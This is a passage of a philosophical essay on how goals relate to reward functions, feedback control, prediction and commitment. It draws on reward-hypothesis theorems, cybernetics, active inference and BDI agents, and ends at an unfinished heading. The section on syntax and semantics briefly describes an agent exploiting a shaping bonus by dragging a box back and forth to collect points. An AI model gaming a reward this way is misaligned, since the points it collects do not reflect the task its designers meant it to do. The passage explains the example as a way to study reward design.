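*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by starting from outcomes. It defines a goal as a preference ordering over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. It gives five conditions under which a Markov reward can replace such an ordering.

Four conditions come from the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, it also prefers a coin toss between $A$ and $C$ to the same coin toss between $B$ and $C$. Continuity means that if the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. Together these conditions guarantee a utility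 function $u$, which gives each history a number so that the agent prefers gambles with higher expected utility. We could then treat each change in utility as a reward, but computing that reward might require remembering the whole history.

The fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, makes this memory unnecessary. Write $t \cdot A$ for the gamble $A$ with one more experience, $t$, added at the start. The condition says that the agent must prefer $t \cdot A$ to $t \cdot B$ by $\gamma(t)$ times as much as it prefers $A$ to $B$, where $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference ordering meets all five conditions if and only if its utility function has the form

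$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the experience $t$ and $\gamma(t)$ is the weight given to the rest of the history, $h$.

The same-direction task fails the fifth condition. Let $N$ be a move north and $E$ a move east. The equation implies that

$$u(N \cdot N) - u(N \cdot E) = \gamma(N)\,[u(N) - u(E)]$$

$$u(E \cdot N) - u(E \cdot E) = \gamma(E)\,[u(N) - u(E)]$$

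After a move north, another move north should be better than a move east, so the first line must be positive. After a move east, a move north should be worse than another move east, so the second line must be negative. This is impossible because neither value of $\gamma$ can be negative.

Other goals fail other conditions. Suppose Oscar wants to move as many boxes an hour as possible while keeping his average noise at or below 10 units. A quiet method moves 5 boxes an hour with a noise of 10, and a loud one moves 8 with a noise of 12. He prefers the quiet method because the loud one exceeds the limit. Now suppose he tosses a coin each hour to decide whether to work or rest, and resting moves no boxes and makes no noise. The quiet method then averages 2.5 boxes and 5 units of noise, and the loud one averages 4 boxes and 6 units. Both are within the limit, so his preference switches to the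 loud method, which violates independence.

A dislike of risk can violate the fifth condition. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total enough, it should choose the opposite of whatever it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can teach it to do this only if the state includes what it received. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express risk-sensitive tasks and tasks with several objectives.

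Completeness may be the most doubtful condition for human goals. Some philosophers hold that values such as justice and mercy are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals that allow for incomparable or incommensurable values. Anyone who writes a reward function therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the relevant values can be compared.

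The theorem establishes which preference orderings can be expressed as rewards. Bowling and colleagues make clear that they are assuming every goal is a preference ordering. This assumption excludes one of the examples from 2021, in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so a preference over histories cannot separate them. This seems right for goals that concern results, but wrong for someone who aims to be the sort of guard who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. An ordering also doesn't specify how good a result must be to meet the goal. Oscar could rank the box's positions by their closeness to 100 centimetres and still not know when to stop.

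### Programs

Gareth Wild's goal was to park in every space in a grocery store's car park. His car's final position isn't enough to tell whether he succeeded, because success also depends on where he parked on earlier visits. A preference over histories could express his goal, but ranking every possible history would be hopeless. A short program can express it by keeping a record of the spaces he hasn't used and stopping when none remain.

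Wild's project is an example from *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024). The lead author is the cognitive scientist Guy Davidson, not the philosopher Donald Davidson. The researchers asked people online to explore a virtual version of a child's bedroom, full of toys, and invent a single-player game with a scoring rule. They then translated 98 of the games by hand into programs in a formal language. Each program combines tests of how objects are related, such as whether a ball is in a bin, with terms for the order of events, such as "then" and "until". Running a program on a record of someone's play produces a score.

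In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Describing this goal as a region of final states would leave out the rule about staying on the rug, since the player could step off and back on again. Writing goals as programs also makes it easy to build new goals from old parts. The five most common structures made up almost half of all the structures in the games, and half of the distinct structures appeared only once.

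Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates new games, and asked 100 people to rate its games alongside human ones. Generated games that shared their broad features with some human game were not rated significantly differently from human games on any of seven measures, including fun and human likeness. Generated games without a human counterpart did worse on several. The first result is only weak evidence that the matched games are as good as human ones, because the estimated difference in human likeness was 0.2 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of nearly 0.3, and a real difference of half a point could easily have gone undetected.

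Goals outside games are harder to write as programs. The participants had to invent something scorable, and the researchers excluded games that were unclear or needed too much interpretation. Davidson and colleagues concede that they do not know how to write "I want to do well in school" as a well-formed program. The goal is easy to state in English, but someone then has to decide what counts as doing well. Writing a program means settling such questions in advance, which is useful for a test but can misrepresent a vague goal.

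### Goal spaces

Oscar might want the box at 100 centimetres today and at 40 tomorrow. In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, an agent's policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs, so one policy can serve many goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes such agents as using a goal-embedding function, which encodes each goal as a constraint on states, and a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards that goal.

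For the box, let the goal be a target position $z$, and let success mean stopping within 10 centimetres of it. If the box is now at $x$, short of the target, and $c = 1$, a suitable policy is

$$u = 1 + \frac{z - x}{20}$$

When the box starts at 0, this formula gives a push of 6 for a target of 100 and 3 for a target of 40. It also covers targets Oscar has never tried.

| | What it contains | For the box |
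|---|---|---|
| Patient space | States the patient can be in | Positions along the line |
| Goal region | Patient states that count as success | 90 to 110 cm, when $z = 100$ |
| Goal space | Goals the agent can adopt | All the targets $z$ |
| Reward space | Values the reward can take | 0 and 1 |

Each goal here corresponds to one target position, so the goal space looks like a copy of the patient space. If Oscar could also choose how precise to be, describing each goal would take two numbers, a target and a tolerance, while describing the patient would still take only one.

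Goals can also be near or far, and the distance need not match the physical one. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, study agents that pay 1 for each step across a grid. The lowest expected cost of getting from a state to a goal behaves much like a distance. It is never negative, it is zero only at the goal, and no detour is ever shorter than the direct route. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ between the outward and return journeys. Archer and colleagues then add the cost of thinking. An agent uses more information when its choice in a particular state departs from its usual mix of actions. If $I$ is the information used along the way and $D$ is the expected number of steps, the total cost is

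$$F = \frac{1}{\beta} I + D$$

where a small $\beta$ makes information expensive.

On a grid of 25 squares, each corner is four steps from the centre. For an agent that cares mostly about speed, going from the centre to a corner takes 1.42 bits of information. The return trip takes 5.42 bits because the agent has to stop itself at the centre, with no walls to stop it as there are at the corner. When using information is penalised more heavily, the four corners become closer together as measured by the penalty for travelling between them, although they are the furthest apart in steps. This assumes that an agent that hits a wall only loses a move. If hitting a wall also harmed the agent, Archer and colleagues expect that the corners would move apart instead.

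When the penalty on information is very high, even the rule about detours fails. In one case on a grid of 49 squares, the effort of going from a corner to the square beside it is 73.9 with a single policy. Going by way of a third square, with a separate policy for each leg, reduces it to 10.92. This comparison leaves out the effort of storing two policies and switching between them, so it probably overstates the benefit. The case still matters for convexity, because betweenness relies on distances that add up along a route. Oscar can safely interpolate between positions of the box, but he should not assume that the effort of reaching them follows the same geometry.

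### Syntax and semantics

Two observers may write down different reward functions for the same agent and still agree about its goal. To explain why, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics between *syntax*, the form of an expression and how its parts combine, and *semantics*, what the expression means. They treat rewards as syntax and propose that a reward function's meaning is the preference it induces over policies. A single reward value, such as 7, has no meaning by itself. If Oscar gets 10 for success instead of 1, and 0 for failure either way, his ranking of policies stays the same, so the two reward functions express the same goal.

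Some changes that look harmless alter the meaning. If a trainer adds a bonus of 1 for every centimetre the box moves towards 100, Oscar can slide the box forward 50 centimetres, drag it back and slide it forward again, collecting 50 points each time. If he also loses 1 for every centimetre the box moves away from 100, the round trip earns nothing and his best policies stay the same. Abel and Ho cite a general result from Andrew Ng and colleagues that such bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they take the form of a difference between the values assigned to two states.

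The distinction also allows a fairer comparison between ways of writing goals. Markov rewards make it easy to compute good policies step by step, but formulas that refer to time can express more, including the order of events. Even when two goals have the same meaning, one may be more useful than the other. Abel and Ho suggest that "cook at home more" is a better starting point for planning than "eat out less", since it is easier to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid.

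Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 theorem when they say informally that *every* finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that Markov rewards cannot express. The original theorem is only that some environments have such a set. An environment with a single state is a counterexample to the informal version, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action expresses any set of acceptable policies.

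Their account of meaning also needs care, because different goals can produce the same ranking of policies in a particular environment. In an orchard where every red fruit is sweet, an animal that seeks red fruit and one that seeks sweet fruit rank all policies alike. If meaning were the ranking of policies in that orchard, the two animals would have the same goal, and the appearance of a red, sour fruit would give them different goals for no clear reason. Bowling and colleagues' use of histories works better because they define preferences before specifying any environment. The two animals rank a history containing a red, sour fruit differently, even if no such fruit ever grows in the orchard.

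### Whether the goal shapes the description

All of this starts with a description of states and adds a goal. Amir and colleagues argue that for living agents the goal comes before the description, or at least at the same time. On a busy road, someone crossing needs to keep track of the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to know which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free.

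Amir and colleagues trace the usual approach to David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. In reinforcement learning, the set of states describes the facts and the reward function adds the values. The reward depends on the state, but not vice versa. As an alternative, they draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things together because they serve the same purpose. On this view, a thirsty person groups various objects as "cups" because she can drink from them.

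To make this precise, Amir and colleagues define a goal $g$ as a preference over probability distributions of experiences, much as Bowling and colleagues do. They then group together all the distributions that are equally good for the goal. If $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of distributions and $\sim_g$ means "equally good for $g$", the agent's states are

$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g$$

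which means that each state is one group of equally good distributions. They call these groups *telic states*, from the Greek for "end". In their example, a person can walk to a park by any of six routes. If she only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee, they split into routes that pass her favourite café and routes that don't. Learning then means changing her policy until the experiences it produces resemble those in the group she wants.

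Real agents cannot detect tiny differences in probability, so Amir and colleagues also count distributions as equally good when their chances of success differ only slightly. But the distributions then no longer fall into separate groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, chances of 0.90 and 0.94 count as equal, and so do 0.94 and 0.98, but 0.90 and 0.98 do not.

A goal alone also can't determine everything an agent has to distinguish. Suppose Oscar sorted the box's positions only by whether they were inside the region from 90 to 110 centimetres. He would treat a box at 0 and a box at 30 as the same, but the first needs a push between 5.5 and 6.5 and the second needs one between 4 and 5, so no single push works for both. To act well, he must also keep the distinctions that matter to the event mapping. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that grouping past experience by telic state discards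 information and may lead to worse choices. They still predict that agents with telic states would learn long sequences with rare rewards faster than standard agents, because the goal would determine what they remember.

Keeping facts separate from values helps when goals change. A walker who has stored only "routes to the park" has to start again when she wants coffee, whereas one who knows the streets can work out a new route at once. Abel and Ho describe research by Ho and others suggesting that people compromise by building a simplified model for each task from more detailed knowledge. A driver planning a trip across a familiar town leaves out the bike paths because a car can't use them. She still knows where they are and can include them if she decides to cycle.

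## Checking how the action is chosen

Two systems can act on the same patient and reach the same goal region equally often, yet choose their actions in different ways. The simplest systems don't use the goal to choose, because a designer or a history of past success has already fixed the response. Others respond to the difference between the patient's present state and the goal. Some predict what each action would do, and a few start from the goal and work out what has to happen first. An intentional agent must act because of a result it predicts, so only systems that predict can qualify.

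### Reactions and feedback

A machine that always pushes the box with a strength of 6 has a fixed reaction. On the smooth floor, where $c = 1$, it puts the box at 100 centimetres every time, in the middle of Oscar's goal region. Somebody may have chosen 6 to reach that region, but the machine contains only the number. On the rougher floor it leaves the box at 60 centimetres, and it still pushes with a strength of 6 the next time.

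A thermostat is more flexible. Suppose it turns the heating on when a room falls below 19 degrees and off when the room rises above 21. The patient is the air in the room, and the two settings mark the edges of the goal region. If someone opens a window, the heating stays on for longer. The thermostat needs no information about windows, because it responds to the error, not its cause. Engineers call this negative feedback.

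The thermostat also has no information about what heating does. If an electrician connects it to a cooling unit by mistake, it will turn the unit on when the room is cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. Even with the right wiring, it tends to overshoot because radiators stay hot after the boiler stops. A controller would be predicting if it had learned that the radiators would add another degree and switched off early for that reason.

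Feedback can work very well without prediction. A device could push the box with a strength of 3.5, check where it is, and repeat this until the box is between 90 and 110 centimetres. On the smooth floor each push moves the box 50 centimetres, so the device needs two pushes. On the rougher floor each push moves it 10 centimetres, so the device needs nine. It succeeds on both floors without estimating the friction.

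### The classification of 1943

The best-known attempt to classify such mechanisms is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They wanted to make purpose a scientific concept again, and their short essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

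"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out, and deliberately leaves out the object's internal structure. Each division after the first applies only to things that passed the one before.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
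| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour on the way? | Feedback: a machine that steers towards a moving light | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object extrapolate the goal's path? | Predictive: a cat running to where a mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

A cat chasing a mouse needs only first-order prediction, because it predicts only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target needs second-order prediction, because they must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. An archer needs prediction of a higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that the nervous systems of rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might partly explain the gap between humans and other mammals.

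In this scheme, "predictive" refers to predicting what the target will do, as the cat does. In the four-part account, prediction concerns the result of the agent's own action, so Oscar has to predict what his push will do. His box stays still until he touches it, so there is no path to extrapolate. The stone-thrower is the first case in the series that clearly requires the agent to predict the result of its own action.

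The energy test is also hard to defend. A gull that glides back to its nest on a rising wind is passive by this test, and if only active behaviour can be purposeful, its flight home would have no purpose. The source of a movement's energy seems to be the wrong criterion for purpose.

The essay is more convincing on how feedback guides movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that when we decide to drink from a glass, we select a purpose, not a series of muscle contractions, and the rest follows automatically. They compare patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, to machines whose corrections are too strong. Such a machine overshoots its target, then overshoots further the other way, and swings more and more widely. Similarly, when a patient tries to drink, the hand swings more as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. But the patient has already chosen to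 drink, and the fault is in carrying out that choice. This suggests that feedback and the selection of a purpose are separate.

### Whether feedback is enough for purpose

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions, noting that they count a motionless object as behaving whenever other things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, replied with some irritation that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper, including the claim that a system may reach a final condition. Almost everything reaches some final condition, whether or not it has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which plainly has a goal, with a pendulum coming to rest. An account based on the tendency to reach a state has to explain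 why the pendulum is different. The 1943 answer would be that the pendulum is passive, but this doesn't separate it from the gull, which is also passive.

A more fundamental objection is that feedback involves no foresight. A generation earlier, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* had provisionally defined a purposeful action as one determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition because it has no expectations. It turns the heating on because the room *is* cold, and nothing in the process represents the later warm room.

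Searches for missing things raise the same problem. Suppose Oscar looks through his shed for a trolley that the neighbour has borrowed. No signal from the trolley can guide him, since it isn't there. A defender of feedback can reply that Oscar compares what he sees with an inner description of the trolley and keeps going while the two fail to match, so the feedback comes from the description. This is a good reply, but it puts a representation of the goal inside the agent, and the 1943 method excludes the agent's inner workings.

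Feedback isn't always necessary either. A basketball player throws the ball in order to score, even though she can't correct its flight after she lets go. Rosenblueth and colleagues claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also list a snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without it. They reconcile the two claims by requiring only signals from the goal at *some* time, which for the snake means little more than having seen the frog. Feedback can still be the test for a broad notion of goal-directedness that covers thermostats and torpedoes, but it is the wrong test for whether Oscar pushed the box because of what he thought would happen.

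### Choosing by the predicted result

The four-part account needs a rule for choosing when the agent is unsure of the counterforces. The natural one is to pick the action whose predicted result has the highest probability of lying in the goal region. Let $A$ be the set of actions on offer, and let $p$, $c$, $G$ and $\hat{f}$ have the same meanings as before. Then the agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \hat{P}\big(p + \hat{f}(a, c) \in G\big)$$

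where $\hat{P}$ is the agent's own estimate of the probability. The earlier formula that compared policies used the true chances of arrival, so it measures how good a choice is. This one describes how the agent makes it, from its own beliefs.

Suppose Oscar has one push and can't tell which floor he is on, so $c$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability. He can push with a strength of 4, 6 or 8.

| Push | Result if $c = 1$ | Result if $c = 3$ | Probability of 90 to 110 cm |
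|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 cm | 20 cm | 0 |
| 6 | 100 cm | 60 cm | 0.5 |
| 8 | 140 cm | 100 cm | 0.5 |

The rule excludes the push of 4 and leaves a tie between the other two. If Oscar dislikes effort, he'll choose 6. If he comes to think the rougher floor is slightly more likely, the rule requires 8. The machine that always pushes with 6 would have done just as well as Oscar while the floors were equally likely, but it would keep pushing with 6 after the odds changed.

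If the rule is simplified to predict one average result for each action, it can favour an action that never achieves the goal. For example, a push of 7 moves the box 120 centimetres on one floor and 80 on the other. The average is 100, which is within the goal region, but the box doesn't land there on either floor.

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, give a definition close to one half of the rule. They define the *intent* of an action as the distribution over next states that the action should produce. The action satisfies its intent to a degree $\varepsilon$ if the real distribution $P$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the desired one, $Q$, where the distance between them is

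$$d(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

If the intent of a push of 6 is to put the box at 100 centimetres, the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$. If the box always stopped at 95 centimetres, the distance would be 1, the worst possible score, even though the box would be inside Oscar's goal region.

Intents don't determine which action the agent chooses, which is the other half of the rule. Khetarpal and colleagues note that a coffee machine lets an agent make coffee even when the agent has an upset stomach or ought to go to bed. They also prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with intents instead of a true model of its environment. For an agent that earns at most 1 per step and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, the loss is at most $180\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the prediction error. With an error of 0.01, the agent loses at most 1.8.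 With an error of 0.1, the limit is 18, but the agent can never earn more than 10 in total, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Small prediction errors may cause large losses over a long plan.

If the only available pushes are 4 and 5, the rule can't choose between them, because neither can get the box into the goal region at once and both score zero. Oscar could pick the push that gets the box closer, but that isn't always the better push.

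### Planning back from the goal

Suppose Oscar knows he is on the rougher floor and can push as often as he likes, but only forwards and only with strength 4, which moves the box 20 centimetres, or strength 6, which moves it 60. A patch of glue at 60 centimetres holds any box that stops on it but doesn't slow one that slides across. From the start, the stronger push gets the box closer to 100 centimetres than the weaker one does, but it leaves the box permanently stuck on the glue.

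He can avoid this by working backwards. The box can reach 100 in one push from 40 or from 80. It can reach one of those from 20, and it can reach 20 from 0.

| Pushes still needed | Positions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 cm |
| 1 | 40 and 80 cm |
| 2 | 20 cm |
| 3 | 0 cm |

The glue at 60 never appears in the table, so the first push has to be 4. After that, either push will do.

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, reserve "intentional" for behaviour of this sort. They work within active inference, a theory on which organisms act so as to keep what they sense unsurprising. They distinguish three kinds of behaviour. *Reactive* behaviour involves no anticipation of consequences, and their examples include a thermostat and an agent that looks up the action with the highest stored value. *Sentient* behaviour depends on predictions of what the agent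 will sense after acting. *Intentional* behaviour also aims at a particular end state. They suggest that insects might be sentient but not intentional, while mammals might be both. "Sentient" is a technical term here, and they leave open whether their approach can explain feeling.

Their sentient agent scores each option by its expected cost minus the information it expects to gain, and favours low scores. The intentional agent adds a large penalty for any step that leads to a dead end. It finds the dead ends by the method in the table. If $g$ is the intended state, the agent computes

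$$I_0 = \{g\}, \qquad I_{n+1} = I_n \cup \{s : \text{some action can take } s \text{ into } I_n\}$$

until its present state first appears, in $I_n$ say, and then takes only actions that lead into $I_{n-1}$. "Can" means with a probability above some small threshold. The calculation is cheap because every entry is simply true or false.

Friston and colleagues tested this on the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. In 2022 a laboratory had reported that neurons grown in a dish learned to play it. Nobody knows what would reward a dish of neurons, so the experimenters instead sent in unpredictable noise whenever the paddle missed. Friston's group simulated this with an agent that had no goal. On a grid of 5 by 6 squares, it missed every ball for the first 150 of 512 time steps, then managed rallies of up to seven hits. On a harder 8 by 4 grid, its rallies never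 exceeded four hits. They then gave an agent the intended state of hitting the ball. On the harder grid, it produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after about three minutes.

The agent without a goal had learned that misses lead to unpredictable input, and it avoided them when they were about to happen. Anybody watching would say that it was trying to hit the ball, but if the unpredictable input had followed hits instead, it would presumably have learned to miss.

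In a maze, an agent's route depended on both its target and how strongly it disliked certain squares. The agent explored for 256 steps and learned which squares were unpleasant. When its dislike was weak, it took a short cut across one of them to its target, but when its dislike was strong, it found a route of about 20 steps that avoided them.

The largest difference came from a version of the Tower of Hanoi with four coloured balls, three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents tried the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem, and both evaluated only their next move. The agent that only preferred outcomes resembling the target failed on every problem that needed five moves or more. The agent that worked backwards solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more.

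These results are good evidence that working backwards is efficient, but they do little to support a line between sentient and intentional behaviour. The successful agent looked only one move ahead, but it also had a calculation that reached back as far as 64 moves, and its rival had nothing comparable. A planner that searched forwards through a few hundred arrangements would have solved the problems too. Both agents started with accurate knowledge of which moves were possible, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only agents that have such knowledge and a precise goal. With a low threshold, the method treats a route that works one time in ten as open, the same as a route that always works.

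I doubt the line is in the right place for judging purpose. The weaker Hanoi agent has a patient and a target arrangement, predicts what each move would do, and chooses moves because of that prediction. On the four-part account it already acts intentionally, though short-sightedly. A baby that reaches for a rattle may need only a rough prediction about its arm, yet Friston and colleagues also conclude that a baby cannot, by definition, act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of the hidden states behind what it senses.

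They claim too that reinforcement learning can't explain sentient or intentional behaviour, since their agents optimise no reward. Yet somebody told the Pong agent which states to aim for, and a reward function could have contained the same information. What sets the agent apart is how it uses the information. Some reinforcement learners also simulate possible futures before acting, so the name of the training method doesn't settle how a system chooses. (Some theorems do limit how much an agent can achieve without a predictive model.)

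### A robot that learns which paint to use

In all of these simulations except Pong and the maze, the agent had its knowledge from the start. Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, describe a simulated robot that learns the results of its actions and then uses that knowledge to get what it wants. The robot is a vehicle with an arm, and its world contains small coloured cubes that serve as canvases and tall blocks that serve as buckets of paint. Fixed, arbitrary rules determine what colour a canvas turns when the robot paints it. For example, red paint on a blue canvas might produce yellow.

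Tekülve and Schöner (2019), in *Neural dynamic concepts for intentional systems*, explain how the robot learns these rules. When it sees a canvas change colour during painting, it links an unused node in its network to the colours of the paint, the canvas and the result. This single experience is enough to turn the node into a belief. If an active belief predicted a different colour, the mismatch switches that belief off and the robot forms a new one.

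In the notation of the choice rule, each belief is one entry of $\hat{f}$, and the robot reads the entries backwards, starting from the result. A desire for yellow activates the belief whose result is yellow, and that belief specifies which colours of paint and canvas to look for. The robot recalls where it saw a red bucket, drives there, collects paint, finds a blue canvas and sprays it.

Each of these steps has to continue for as long as it takes and then stop. The network therefore represents the predicted end of each step separately from the intention to take it. When what the robot perceives matches the prediction, a signal switches the intention off and releases the next one. A second signal registers failure. In one run the robot couldn't remember a canvas of the colour it needed, so it began to explore. It found an object of the right colour, rejected it because it was a bucket, and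 kept exploring until it found a canvas and painted it.

The robot shows that continuous activity in a neural network can produce a suitable sequence of actions for a desired result, using knowledge the network learned itself. This is an achievement because many comparable models rely on an ordinary computer program for the difficult steps. But Tekülve and Schöner admit that the robot's goals are "entirely trivial and static", because the designers fix a colour and the robot pursues it. They also built in the order of collecting paint before applying it. The rules of colour never vary, so the robot doesn't need to weigh probabilities. Only one belief can be active at a time, so it doesn't compare the likely results of several options as the choice rule requires. I also see nothing in the design that would let it plan two coats, one to make a colour that the other needs. Their evidence is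 a few example runs, which show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

### Commitment

Much of the robot's machinery exists to keep one intention going while other objects and possible actions compete for control. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that agents like us need lasting intentions because we have limited time to think and have to coordinate what we do now with what we and other people will do later. Intentions settle questions in advance, and an agent that reopened every question at every moment would get very little done.

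Oscar's tie is a simple example. Pushes of 6 and 8 are equally good by the choice rule, and further calculation will not separate them. If he decides on 8, the choice is settled, although he has learned nothing new about the floor. He can now put on his heavy boots and ask the neighbour to stand further back.

For Bratman, the decision shapes Oscar's later choices. It gives him the problem of how to produce a push of 8, and it rules out options that don't fit, such as lending the neighbour his boots. It also resists reconsideration, so he doesn't start comparing pushes again unless something relevant changes. Desires do none of this. Oscar can rationally want both to move the box on Saturday and to spend all of Saturday at the beach, but he can't rationally *intend* both if he believes he has time for only one.

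Commitment can look like stubbornness. If Oscar discovers that the floor is smooth, a push of 8 will send the box 40 centimetres too far, and having decided on that push is no reason to make it. Bratman agrees that an intention can't create a good reason out of nothing. He claims that an agent whose policy is usually to leave its decisions alone may do better over time than one without that policy, even if it sometimes sticks to a bad decision.

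Programmers have tested this idea. Belief-desire-intention software, which Rao and Georgeff did much to develop from Bratman's theory, stores beliefs, desires, and intentions, which are the plans the program has adopted. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs, looks in a library for plans that suit the situation, adopts one, carries out a step, and drops any intention that it has achieved or now believes to be impossible. Rao and Georgeff also described three degrees of commitment. A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an *open-minded* agent gives up if it no longer has the goal.

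In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff compared such agents in a simulated world where targets appeared and disappeared. Bold agents finished each plan before thinking again, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and worse when it changed fast. This supports Bratman's view that the value of commitment depends on circumstances, at least for agents whose thinking takes time.

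Labeling part of a program an "intention" doesn't show that the program is an intentional agent. A typical plan in its library pairs a situation with a recipe, such as "if the box is at 0 and the floor is smooth, push with a strength of 6". The program can adopt this plan, commit to it and drop it once it succeeds without estimating where the box will stop. In that case, the programmer made the prediction, and the program is committed to following a recipe.

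## Whether the agent must represent what it acts on

Suppose somebody fills Oscar's box with books, which raises the counterforce $c$ from 1 to 3. His usual push of 6 now moves the box only 60 centimetres, so it stops short of the region from 90 to 110. An agent that keeps track of $c$ pushes with a strength of 8 instead, and the box stops at 100.

The successful agent's push varies with the load, so something in the agent must vary with the load too, though it may not be much. The rule "push with a strength of $c + 5$" is right for both loads, but an agent with only this rule can't work out where a push of 7 would leave the box. The four-part account requires a prediction, so it matters whether success can ever guarantee that an agent has one. Two cyberneticians thought in 1970 that they had proved something close to such a guarantee, and researchers at Google DeepMind proved a stronger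 result in 2025.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps a system's outcomes steady, as an air traffic controller does for an airport. People who design regulators often start by building a model of the system. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that this step is necessary, and that a brain must also model what it regulates.

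Let $S$ be the set of states the system can be in, $R$ the set of the regulator's actions and $Z$ the set of outcomes. Each action in each state leads to one outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary, is as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k) \log p(z_k)$$

Suppose the box is light ($c = 1$) or heavy ($c = 3$) with equal probability. If Oscar always pushes with 6, the box stops at 100 half the time and at 60 the other half, so the entropy of its stopping point is 1 bit. If he pushes with 6 for the light box and 8 for the heavy one, it always stops at 100 and the entropy is zero.

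By the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping $h: S \to R$, so the state of the system determines the regulator's action. The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes took two different actions in the same state, with different outcomes, it could take one slightly more often and the other slightly less, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can get $h$ by keeping one action for each state and deleting the rest, without changing any result. For the box, $h(1) = 6$ and $h(3) = 8$.

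Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because $h$ maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. That is a very weak sense of "model". If a wall stops the box at 100 centimetres, a push of 8 gives the same result for both loads, and the constant mapping $h(1) = h(3) = 8$ counts as a model of the load even though the push doesn't depend on it. The theorem also doesn't require the box to stop where anyone wants it. Pushes of 4 for the light box and 6 for the heavy one always leave it at 60 centimetres, so the entropy is zero.

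Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also lets the regulator respond to the system's state directly, so a device that merely copied its input could qualify. His extension of the proof covers regulators that have to infer the state from other evidence, but shows only that they behave *as if* they first worked out the state and then chose. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and set these aside as unnecessarily complex. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that a definition of "internal model" this permissive provides no evidence that good agents need one, which seems right for the 1970 theorem.

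### Two repairs

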